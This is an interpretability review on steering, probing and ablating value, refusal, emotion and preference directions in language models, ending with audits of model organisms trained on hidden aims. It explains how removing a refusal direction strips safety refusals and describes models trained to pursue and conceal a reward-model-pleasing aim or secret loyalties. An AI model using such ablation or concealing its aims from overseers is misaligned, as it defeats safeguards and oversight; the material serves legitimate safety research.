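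In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was a search in Qwen2.5 7B that excluded the most prominent directions of variation and the ordinary DAS direction. About 30% of its successes on the grammar task looked suspicious. However, the check caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was unusual. Patches through unused pathways therefore seem to be rare with standard methods, but they are a serious risk when an optimiser can search for any direction that works.

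Comparing the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole activation can reveal part of the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the two-number example, patching along (0.71, 0.71) raises the second number by 1 and patching along (0.71, −0.71) lowers it by 1, so the total is zero. If one direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, the rest of the activation must have an opposing effect.

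On a benchmark called CausalGym, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, from rewarding ever larger effects to matching the effect of switching the whole input. Most of the excess disappeared, so it came mainly from the objective. Training a value vector to make a model favour certain answers as strongly as possible could inflate its effect in the same way, so a large effect is not a reason to prefer that vector to a difference in means.

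### Refusal

Researchers have tested these claims most thoroughly on refusal, a model's tendency to decline requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction made chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. In a later replication, reported in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, so it accounted for much but not all of the behaviour.

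Neither experiment tests uniqueness. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* by training directions on the model's output, and they found cones of refusal directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions with no negative weights. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8) but not (0.6, −0.8). Every model they tested had refusal cones with up to five dimensions, but a larger share of the mixtures worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose, especially in smaller models.

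A cone of refusal directions could still belong to one mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one of two perpendicular directions also weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between can turn a change along one into a change along the other. They therefore used a stricter standard, which counts two directions as independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions approximately met this standard. Each additional direction had less effect by itself, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one.

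The independent refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found are good evidence against a unique refusal direction. They are weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses all of them, because an optimiser selected them for their effect on the output. Wollschläger and colleagues also found input texts that lowered the projection onto one of these directions, so text alone can change the model's activations along it. But an optimiser wrote those texts too, so ordinary text may not have the same effect.

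In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 kinds of request, including harmful ones, ones with missing information and ones beyond the model's abilities. The directions were typically 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6), but steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. The refusals differed mainly in style, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for more information.

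Ablating the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined about 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. If Joad and colleagues had only steered, the 11 directions would have looked like interchangeable ways to control a single refusal mechanism. Part of the similarity under steering may be a ceiling effect, because the models refused almost everything at the strengths they report.

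The refusal direction might represent whether a request is harmful, or only whether the model will refuse it. Zhao and colleagues separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Some harmless requests that the model refused still clustered with the harmless ones at the last token of the request, so the model seemed to refuse requests it represented as harmless.

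*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* tested the two directions causally by adding a question to harmless requests about whether they could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of the post objected that answering "No" is not a refusal. The team replied that the refusal direction mostly promotes the words a model uses to refuse, and that the model may have no deeper concept of declining.

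That reply weakens half of the test. If the refusal direction promotes "No", the answer would stay at "No" whatever happened to the model's judgement. The harmfulness result is more convincing because the answer moved away from the wording of a refusal. A value vector for "harm avoidance" that is extracted by comparing refused requests with answered ones may therefore mostly represent how refusals begin. Like the con artist's honesty direction, the harmfulness direction doesn't show what the model favours.

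### Character traits and training data

Steering evidence is easier to trust when the same direction also predicts something that happens without an intervention. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) looks for such evidence about persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. The method needs only a written description of the trait (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). An automated procedure produces replies with and without the trait, and the vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two sets. Subtracting the vector while the model runs suppresses the trait.

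The more informative test concerns fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Before any fine-tuning, Chen and colleagues projected the replies in a training set onto a persona vector, such as the one for sycophancy, and averaged the results. They then subtracted the average for the model's own replies to the same prompts. Larger differences predicted larger increases in the trait after fine-tuning.

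This test doesn't alter activations, so the result can't come from an unnatural intervention. It also connects the vector to a lasting change in the model, which steering doesn't. But it doesn't prove that the direction causes the change. Sycophantic training texts would make a model more sycophantic whether or not training worked through this direction, and someone reading the texts could often predict that. Chen and colleagues report that their method flagged some examples that a language model judge had missed, so the projections seem to add information. The test also doesn't show that the vector is unique, because another direction whose projections rise on the same texts would predict the same changes. To test uniqueness, a researcher could choose training sets for which two candidate vectors predict different changes and see which prediction is correct.

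### Emotion directions

Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion concepts from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises their results. Related emotions had similar directions, and the main axes roughly matched how pleasant and how intense an emotion is. Steering along the directions changed the model's preferences and how often it misbehaved. The model also represented the current speaker's emotion separately from the other speaker's. This finding goes beyond steering because it begins to address whose state a direction represents, the question Berg and Kaiser faced with their vector for good and bad states.

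Like the circle of values, this arrangement could come from the texts. The directions came from stories, and the prompt told the writer not to name the emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that this precaution isn't enough. One story about desperation describes a man who faces arrest, has no job and has lost his wife. Even without the word "desperate", the story contains many words that usually appear near it.

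To test this explanation, the paper uses static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every sentence and so can't represent what is happening in a story. Averages of these vectors reproduced the evidence that emotions can be decoded, including on new topics and when the emotion was not named. Directions built from stories were still 6 to 28 percentage points more accurate than the vectors for the emotion words alone. The paper tested the procedure on new stories because the originals were not public, and it did not test Claude.

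This undermines the decoding evidence more than the steering evidence, since a word list can't change how a model behaves. But steering towards the vocabulary of desperation might make a model continue the way desperate characters do in stories, including by cheating. To better test whether the model itself uses the "desperate" direction, researchers could choose a task that is going badly but contains no emotional language, and replace the model's projection onto that direction with its value from a similar task that is going well. If the model then cheated less, the variation that occurs along the direction without steering would be part of the cause of the cheating.

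### Uneven and reversed effects

Most steering results are averages, which can hide opposite effects on different inputs. If a vector changes the honesty scores of four replies by +4, +3, −1 and −2, the average change is +1, although half the replies became less honest. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) found that a steering vector's effect depends heavily on the input and can disappear after reasonable changes to the prompt.

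Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2025) tested seven ways of prompting a model on the examples used to compute a steering vector. All seven resulting vectors had the intended effect on average, but the effect of each varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. The vectors often pointed in different directions, yet none was clearly better than the others.

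Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the activation differences from different pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, which researchers can check before steering. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), the average points halfway between them and matches neither. An honesty vector could have this problem if admitting a mistake and criticising a friend's novel shift the activations in different directions.

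A latent's label can also fail to describe what the latent causes. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the small model Qwen3 1.7B that fired on statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts". They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the latent's effect, strengthening the latent should have produced more disclaimers. Instead, the model began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and the share of replies with a disclaimer on questions about its identity fell from 87.5% to 34.4% under moderate steering and to zero under strong steering.

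Only 12 of 96 replies at the moderate strength were free of heavy repetition, so damage explains part of this result. A latent with a similar label in Gemma 2 2B gives a cleaner example. Moderately suppressing it cut disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, and the model began to speak as "we" in every reply, with almost no loss of fluency. These labels describe the texts on which the latents fire, but not everything that steering them changes. The finding may not be general. A screen of 50 latents in Qwen found no other clear case, partly because steering usually damaged the text before it was strong enough to change the style.

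The same study shows how ablating one direction at a time can miss a function that several directions share. Suppressing any one of three nearly perpendicular latents left the model able to write a soup recipe or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three sometimes produced text laid out like a recipe but with meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. Apparently the remaining latents could compensate when one was suppressed, as in the example with a and b.

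### Controls for a value vector

A researcher who has steered a model with an honesty vector needs to know whether any push of the same size would have had the same effect. The usual control is a random direction of the same length. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared pushes that disturbed the activations equally, the meaningless codes appeared in 7 of 72 replies with the three latents and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. They also suppressed five other sets of three latents, matched for size, and found no such codes in 360 replies. These sets are a stricter control because a random direction may not correspond to any meaningful feature. Even the random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

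Interventions should also keep activations within the model's natural range. If honesty projections on ordinary replies run from 1 to 5, raising one from 2 to 4 is more informative than raising it to 40. Checking each projection separately isn't enough. In an example based on a proof by Grant and colleagues, ordinary activations fill a circle of radius 1. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie within it, but patching the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Checking how unusual the patched activation looks isn't enough either, and later layers need checking too. In Liu and Chen's pronoun task, patches that worked through planted pathways tended to lie closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes did.

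Side effects help to distinguish directions that have the same main effect. Wollschläger and colleagues trained refusal directions that lowered models' scores on a truthfulness test about 40% less than the difference in means did. Researchers testing an honesty vector should measure factual accuracy, fluency and the expression of other values. Automatic checks for broken text can miss a lot. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested checks that found no faults in some sets of replies whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal.

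These controls don't test whether the honesty vector is the only direction that changes honesty. To test that, the researcher can remove the vector, search for another direction that still changes honesty, and run the same tests on that direction. If the second direction passes on ordinary replies and within the natural range, the model has more than one route to honesty. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed a second route, so the researcher should first show that the same search can find one in a model known to have it.

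## A preference vector tested for use, uniqueness and stability across personas

The preference vector of Gilg and colleagues is the most thoroughly tested direction for a model's values so far. They trained it on a model's choices between tasks, and they claim that such a direction exists, not that it is the only one.

### From 6,000 tasks to one direction

The 6,000 tasks come from five public collections, including one of short everyday instructions and one of prompts that bring values into conflict. The researchers fitted utilities to the choices of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. For Gemma, writing a comic story set in the television series *Outlander* ranks near the top, and a request for ways to bribe disgruntled employees into leaking information ranks near the bottom.

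The probe predicts these utilities from the activation at the end of the prompt. In Gemma, this activation has 5,376 numbers, but the probe had only 4,000 tasks to learn from, so infinitely many weight vectors would fit the training data perfectly. Ridge regression avoids this by minimising

(sum of squared errors) + α‖w‖²

which has a single solution. The penalty on long weight vectors is therefore part of what fixes the direction. The researchers set its strength, α, by checking predictions on 1,000 further tasks.

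On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated at 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's. When the researchers left a topic out of the training data and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87. They also trained a probe on the output of a text encoder, which makes no choices. This second probe did worse, especially on unseen topics, so the preference vector captures more than the encoder's representation of the task's content.

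The direction still depends on the pool of tasks. The researchers left out one collection of tasks at a time and repeated the fit. When they left out the short everyday instructions, the utilities of the remaining tasks hardly changed (a correlation of 0.93 with the originals), but the new direction was 45 degrees from the old one (a cosine similarity of 0.71).

### A score that follows changing preferences

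A probe could reach these correlations by detecting the kinds of task a model usually likes. To test whether the probe measured the model's evaluation of a task or only a description of it, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the change in the probe's score for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The score also followed the choices when preferences conflicted, as in a mathematics problem about cheese for a model that loved mathematics and hated cheese.

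One test uses 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. The researchers inserted a reply that fulfilled the request and read the score at the end of the reply. With Gemma as the default assistant, harmful requests scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. After a prompt describing a character who enjoys cruelty, harmful requests scored 1.15 higher. The encoder's scores stayed negative, moving only from −3.23 to −1.01.

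That is good evidence that the score depends on more than the content of the task, but the encoder results also show how much the wording of the prompt can explain. The encoder's gap shrank by about two-thirds under the evil persona, and an instruction to lie reversed its scores on a different test, which compared true and false statements. The clean reversal for harmful tasks appeared only in Gemma at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at either position, the gap narrowed without changing sign.

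Another possible explanation for the reversal is that the score measures how well a text fits the character rather than how much the character favours the task. A cruel reply, for example, suits a cruel character. Fit and preference are hard to separate because a prompted character has few preferences beyond what suits it. Steering helps separate them because it can make a character choose something that doesn't suit it.

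### Steering the choice and removing the vector

To steer Gemma, the researchers added the vector to the tokens describing one task and subtracted it from the tokens describing the other. The strongest push was 6% of the average length of an activation. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to 0.99 with the strongest push in its favour. Random directions of the same length had no effect. The steering even made the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which is hard to explain if the vector only measures fit with the character or obedience to the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that steering could still affect how much a task stands out in the prompt.

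The researchers chose the layer on a separate set of pairs, though some tasks overlapped, and chose the range of steering strengths after looking at the results. The effect is too large for these choices to matter much. More important, the steering used a probe from layer 23, while the reversal under the evil persona was found with a probe from layer 32. They found that the directions form a stable block from about layer 26, so the evidence for reading preferences and the evidence for changing them concern related but different vectors.

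The removal experiment gave the opposite result from steering. When the researchers removed the vector's direction from every token, Gemma kept its usual choice in 98–99% of pairs, compared with only 75–96% when they removed random directions.

One possible reason is that Gilg and colleagues removed the direction at layers where the model no longer depended on it, but the result was the same at layer 23, where steering works best. They prefer the explanation that the choice depends on many directions, so removing any one of them has little effect. They also mention that removing one of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a change to matter. The random removals count against this, because each also removed only one dimension and some changed up to a quarter of the choices.

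It is unclear why removing random directions did more damage. The removals may have changed the activations by different amounts, even though the directions all had length 1. Some entries of an activation can be much larger than the rest, and a random direction will usually include a little of each. Ridge regression tends to give little weight to directions in which activations vary greatly, so removing its weight vector may have changed the activations much less. This could be tested by measuring how much of the activation each removal took away and comparing directions that took away the same amount.

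Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found a similar combination of results in a maze described in text. An unavoidable wind carries the model to a square that adds or subtracts 15 points, sometimes after a warning. They computed the difference in means between good and bad outcomes, then pushed the small model Qwen3-4B along this direction by no more than the shift a warning causes. This changed 3.8% of actions, compared with at most 1% for perpendicular directions. But removing the direction only reduced the difference between the model's behaviour after good and bad warnings from 0.313 to 0.303.

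Li and colleagues then trained the model on the maze with reinforcement learning and removed outcome directions at three layers. The removal reduced the effect of the warnings by 19%, compared with 2% before training. So the removal test can detect reliance on a direction, and the amount of reliance can change with training. A positive result of this kind would make the null result for the preference vector easier to interpret.

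Gilg and colleagues also located where Gemma holds its choice. They ran the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the activation at the end of the user's message into the original run. This reversed the choice in 57% of cases when they copied all layers, and in more than half when they copied any single layer from 28 to 34. Because they copied whole activations, the result doesn't show that the preference vector carries the choice. Testing that would require copying only the activation's projection onto the vector.

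### Are there other preference directions?

Gilg and colleagues looked for other directions that predict preferences by removing the preference vector from the activations, training a new probe on what remained, and repeating the process. The new probes predicted utilities on familiar topics almost as well as the original, but prediction on unseen topics collapsed after the first removal. They conclude that several directions predict preferences, but only the original generalises, and the later ones mostly pick up features of particular topics.

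The continued success on familiar topics is weaker evidence for several representations than it seems. In the toy honesty example from the first section, honest and dishonest replies differed by (3, 0, 4) on average, but the best probe's weights were (3, 0, 0.25). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of about (−0.3, 0, 3.7), so a new probe can still separate the replies. Removing the direction (3, 0, 4) instead would make the averages equal, and a linear probe fitted by least squares could then do no better than guessing the average.

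The same is true of utilities. Let c be the list of covariances between each entry of the activation and the utility. Removing the direction of c makes every entry uncorrelated with utility, so one removal eliminates all linear prediction of utility on those tasks. The probe's weights usually point in a different direction from c, because they also depend on how the entries vary together. New probes can therefore succeed after the first probe's direction is removed, even if the model has only one preference signal. This could also explain part of the removal result, since removing that direction may have left most of the signal in place.

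The persona tests give better evidence against uniqueness. The researchers used the first three directions to score tasks under about 20 persona prompts. The second direction tracked the personas' utilities nearly as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The third direction's correlation was about 0.50 for personas with positive tastes, but only 0.16 for those that reversed the model's usual preferences. These results are compatible with the claim that the later directions contain only features of particular topics. A direction could combine separate signals for liking mathematics, liking fiction and so on. If each signal changed with the persona, the direction could follow personas and still fail on unseen topics.

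Removing several directions together would help decide between these explanations, provided the set included c and the controls removed equally large parts of the activation. If Gemma's choices then became close to random while it could still describe the tasks accurately, the choices would depend on the directions as a group, though not necessarily on every one of them. Restoring the directions one at a time would then show which are enough to bring the choices back. If the choices stayed the same even though no linear probe could still predict them, the model must be using information in a nonlinear form or at other layers.

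### Better prediction and weaker steering in Qwen

The two models gave very different results:

| Test | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen-3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with utilities, new tasks | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with utilities, unseen topics | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Target task ranked first of 50 after a one-sentence change to a biography | 36 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Harmful tasks score higher under the evil persona | Yes, at the end of the reply | No |
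| Change in probability of choice under steering | 0.94 | 0.06 |

The steering effect was about fifteen times smaller in Qwen, although its probe was more accurate. The researchers tested only ten pairs of tasks at six layers, so they may have missed a better layer. But stronger steering didn't help much, and the effect stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 even when the steering vector was twice as long as the average activation.

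Gilg and colleagues suspect Qwen's mixture-of-experts design. Earlier work found that steering with a single direction is less effective in such models. However, *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports strong effects in a model of the same general design. A vector for autonomy raised the share of tool calls that ran code from 0 to 48%. Those vectors passed through a sparse autoencoder and changed how an agent behaved, not which task it chose, so the experiments aren't directly comparable. They do show that the design doesn't rule out steering with vectors derived from probes. (They also illustrate how misleading a label can be, since the vectors for all five traits mainly made the model act more independently.)

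It is also possible that the Qwen probe reads a by-product of the choice, or that its weights are a poor direction for steering even though they are good for reading. Han and colleagues found a milder version of the second problem in a smaller Qwen model, where steering with probe weights had a weaker effect than steering with a difference in means computed from the same activations. A natural next test is to steer Qwen with the difference in means between high-utility and low-utility tasks.

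### A valence-assent axis found by another route

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, looked for an evaluative direction without fitting utilities. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option". They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The leading direction at layer 28 accounted for 26% of the variation, and projections onto it correlated with the model's answers at 0.89.

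Steering along this direction also changed whether the model judged news headlines positive or negative. It shifted the model's choice between words like "correct" and "incorrect" but not between "apple" and "banana". Projections onto the direction separated true from false statements about alphabetical order. Lu and colleagues call it the valence-assent axis because it combines how good something is with whether the model agrees with it. When they steered the model towards a wrong answer, its output often included made-up reasons for that answer, such as that "i" comes before "h".

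The paper describes the axes for value, valence and truth as almost perfectly aligned, but only the projections onto those axes match that closely. On the alphabet statements, projections onto the value and truth axes had a correlation of 0.995, while the axes themselves had a cosine similarity of 0.64, which puts them roughly 50 degrees apart. For the value and valence axes, the correlation was 0.96 and the cosine similarity was 0.56. Two directions can give nearly the same scores on a narrow set of examples that differ mainly in one way, and still give different scores on other examples.

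The preference vector might be the same direction as the valence-assent axis. It also separates true from false statements, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on choices between tasks. They cite the valence-assent axis as closely related work, but neither study checks whether the two directions coincide, and there seems to be no other direct comparison. The studies used different models, so anyone comparing the directions would first have to extract both from the same model.

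A better test than comparing the angle between the preference and assent directions would use items on which liking and agreement differ. Gemma likes writing fiction, for example, so a request for a story about a city inside the sun should score high on a preference direction, while the claim that such a city exists should score low on an assent direction. If the preference direction tracked liking and the assent direction tracked agreement on such items, they would be different representations that happen to agree in most tests.

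### Whose preferences does the vector measure?

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six prompted personas besides the default assistant: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, the evil character, and Aura, an AI that claims to have experiences. They fitted utilities and trained a probe for each persona, then tested every probe on every other persona.

On the evil persona's activations, the assistant's probe gave scores with a correlation of +0.24 with that persona's own utilities. A probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences would have done badly, because the two personas' utilities have a correlation of −0.15. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe did better than repeating the training persona's preferences would have. The assistant's vector also steered every persona's choices. On open-ended questions, adding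 it made the evil persona more evil, while the assistant's evilness rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

With the assistant excluded, however, the probes' scores correlated more strongly with the utilities of the persona they were trained on (0.67 on average) than with those of the active persona (0.43). The seven preference vectors also had an average cosine similarity of 0.09. The researchers rightly warn against reading much into this figure, because perpendicular directions can still give the same scores. But the probes' imperfect transfer shows that their scores do differ.

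The result was weaker when the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, so that the character was in its weights and not only in a prompt. The assistant's probe then had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe had a correlation of +0.05 with the assistant's. With their own characters' utilities, the correlations were 0.94 and 0.71, respectively.

These near-zero figures are less decisive than they look. The sadist's ranking of topics was roughly the reverse of the assistant's, so a probe that only repeated the assistant's preferences could have scored well below −0.10. By the standard the researchers applied to the evil persona, the figures should be compared with the correlation between the assistant's and the sadist's utilities, not with zero. The experiment also changed both the model and the way of creating the character. In the smaller Llama-3.1-8B,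 the assistant's probe did beat the baseline for all 11 characters that other researchers had created by fine-tuning.

### Directions that change during a conversation

A model can also take on a character without anyone asking it to. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to separate factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They then replayed conversations in which a model gradually adopts an unusual role. In one, the model discusses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Afterwards, the probe still worked on general science questions, but on questions about chakras it scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

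Lampinen and colleagues tried to keep the factuality probe from simply measuring which answer the model was expected to give. In a first experiment, telling the model that it was "opposite day" had reversed both a factuality direction and an ethics direction, so they included opposite-day examples when they trained the probe for the later conversations. The scores still reversed. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Stories the model had merely written had much less effect. The researchers think the representations adapt to the role the model is playing.

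Gilg and colleagues count a similar reversal in favour of the preference vector. A preference direction should reverse when the character's preferences do, but a factuality direction shouldn't, because facts about chakras don't change during a conversation. Both directions may measure something like what the current character endorses, in which case "factuality" was the wrong label from the start and the direction's meaning never changed.

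Steering suggests that this explanation is incomplete, because a direction's causal role can also change, at least sometimes. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty conversation but less likely to do so after the conversation about chakras. After the conversation about consciousness, it still made "Yes" more likely. They took this direction from the token before the answer rather than from the answer itself, so the result doesn't directly test the factuality direction.

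Playing a character doesn't always change what a model represents as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and applied a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the score by only 0.05 for false claims that the person would have believed. Narrow harmful training that made a model broadly malicious raised the score by 0.28 for statements such as denials of historical atrocities. That training also rotated the truth direction, to a cosine similarity of about 0.58 with the original. A similar rotation might be one reason the assistant's probe failed on the fine-tuned sadist.

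The same trait may need a different vector for each persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extracted vectors for traits such as assertiveness under a range of prompted personas. These differed in consistent ways from the default assistant's vectors, and the differences corresponded to changes in steering and in how well probes worked.

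### The assistant as one character among many

Most value directions come from a model in its default role, so it matters how firmly the model stays in that role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged each role's activations over its replies. The main dimension of variation ran from fantastical characters at one end to roles like reviewer and evaluator at the other. The default assistant lay almost at the end with the reviewers. The researchers define the assistant axis as

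(average activation of the default assistant) − (average of the role vectors)

Steering the models away from the assistant persona made them more willing to give themselves human names and life stories. Even without steering, the models drifted away from this persona in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI, though they stayed close to it when helping with code. A preference measured on coding requests may therefore belong to a somewhat different character from the one that talks to a distressed user.

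The axis measures how far a model is from its default character, not what the model values instead. For instance, angel and demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model asked to play a demon gave more harmful answers. The axis is also probably not the same as the preference vector, because adding the preference vector to the evil persona made it more evil, whereas moving a model towards the assistant makes it less harmful.

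Even the default character's direction varies with the setting. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compared vectors for the assistant extracted in different languages. Cosine similarity with the English vector averaged 0.92 for the group of languages whose vectors were closest to it and 0.71 for the group whose vectors were furthest from it.

Some of this structure exists before a model is trained as an assistant. In Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions of variation between roles were nearly identical in the base model and the assistant. Steering base models along the assistant axis made them describe themselves as therapists or consultants. The link between evaluation and choice may develop later. Berg and Kaiser paired one of two meaningless "zones" with a good or bad activation pattern, then switched the steering off and let the model choose between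 the zones. The pattern influenced the choice in a trained assistant but hardly at all in a base model. This influence emerged during direct preference optimisation, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour some replies over others.

### One shared variable or several that overlap

There are two ways to read this evidence. The model may have a single variable for how favourable something is, which each character sets according to its own values. Or each character may have its own representation of what it favours, and these representations overlap because the characters have similar tastes or share some of the same mechanisms.

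The steering results support a shared variable, since one vector changes the choices of every persona. Emotion directions also support it. In the review *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the same representations for emotions whether they belonged to the assistant, the user or a character in a story. But the shared effect on choices could also arise late in the computation, if separate evaluations feed into one signal that picks a task. The bias towards the training persona, the differing trait vectors and the failure with the sadist all fit this second explanation better.

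A mixture of the two would explain most of the results. Suppose that one number in the activation represents the current character's opinion of a task and another always represents the assistant's. For a request to commit fraud, both are −2 when the assistant is active, so training a probe on the assistant can't separate them, and the probe may average them. When the evil persona is active, the numbers become +2 and −2, and the average is 0, only halfway from the assistant's opinion to the evil persona's. Training on several personas would remove the second number's influence on the probe. Consistent with this, Gilg and colleagues found that, with the number of training tasks held constant, using four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71.

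These results do not require an underlying agent with preferences of its own, though one popular view holds that such an agent plays every persona. The researchers looked for one by checking what the probes' scores still had in common after accounting for the training persona and the active one. What remained resembled the preferences of the mathematician, Aura and the strategist about equally, and the mathematician's slightly more than the assistant's. They conclude that no persona serves as a hidden default. However, their test could only have found an agent whose preferences resembled those of one of the seven personas.

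A more direct test would use a probe trained on many personas. Researchers could record the probe's score for each task while Gemma plays the evil character, then insert only those scores into a run where the assistant faces the same choice. If the assistant then made the evil character's choices without otherwise sounding like it, a single variable would encode the values of both. If inserting the scores didn't change the assistant's choices but copying the whole activation did, the evil character's preferences would have to depend on something outside the shared direction.

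## Models with planted aims and audits of released models

Nobody knows Gemma's or Qwen's preferences for certain, so researchers can't check a proposed preference vector against a known answer. They can instead train a known aim into a model and test whether investigators who haven't been told the aim can find it. Researchers call such a model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

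### A hidden aim to please the grader

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the aim of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's replies during training. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), the model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and some were harmful, such as an aversion to sending users to a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

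The five biases left out of this further training help to distinguish a general aim from a collection of habits. A model that had learned only 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five biases. Marks and colleagues found that the model also acted on biases that training had never rewarded, which fits a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Observers would have needed to know which biases the training covered to draw this conclusion from the model's behaviour.

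Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that could examine its activations and its training data all found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and failed. The result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

A follow-up by Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The successful autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data. A latent for reward-model bias would lead an investigator to the passages that activate it most strongly, which describe the fake study. This is useful to a developer who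 has the data, but it is weak evidence that the latent is a unit of the model's aim.

### Success rates by tool

Tests on a single model can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests or opposition to AI regulation. They trained some on demonstrations of the behaviour and others on documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train them not to confess.

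The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The table gives some results, averaged over all targets. In the rows marked "with helper", an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator.

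| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering with an honesty vector | 22.3% |

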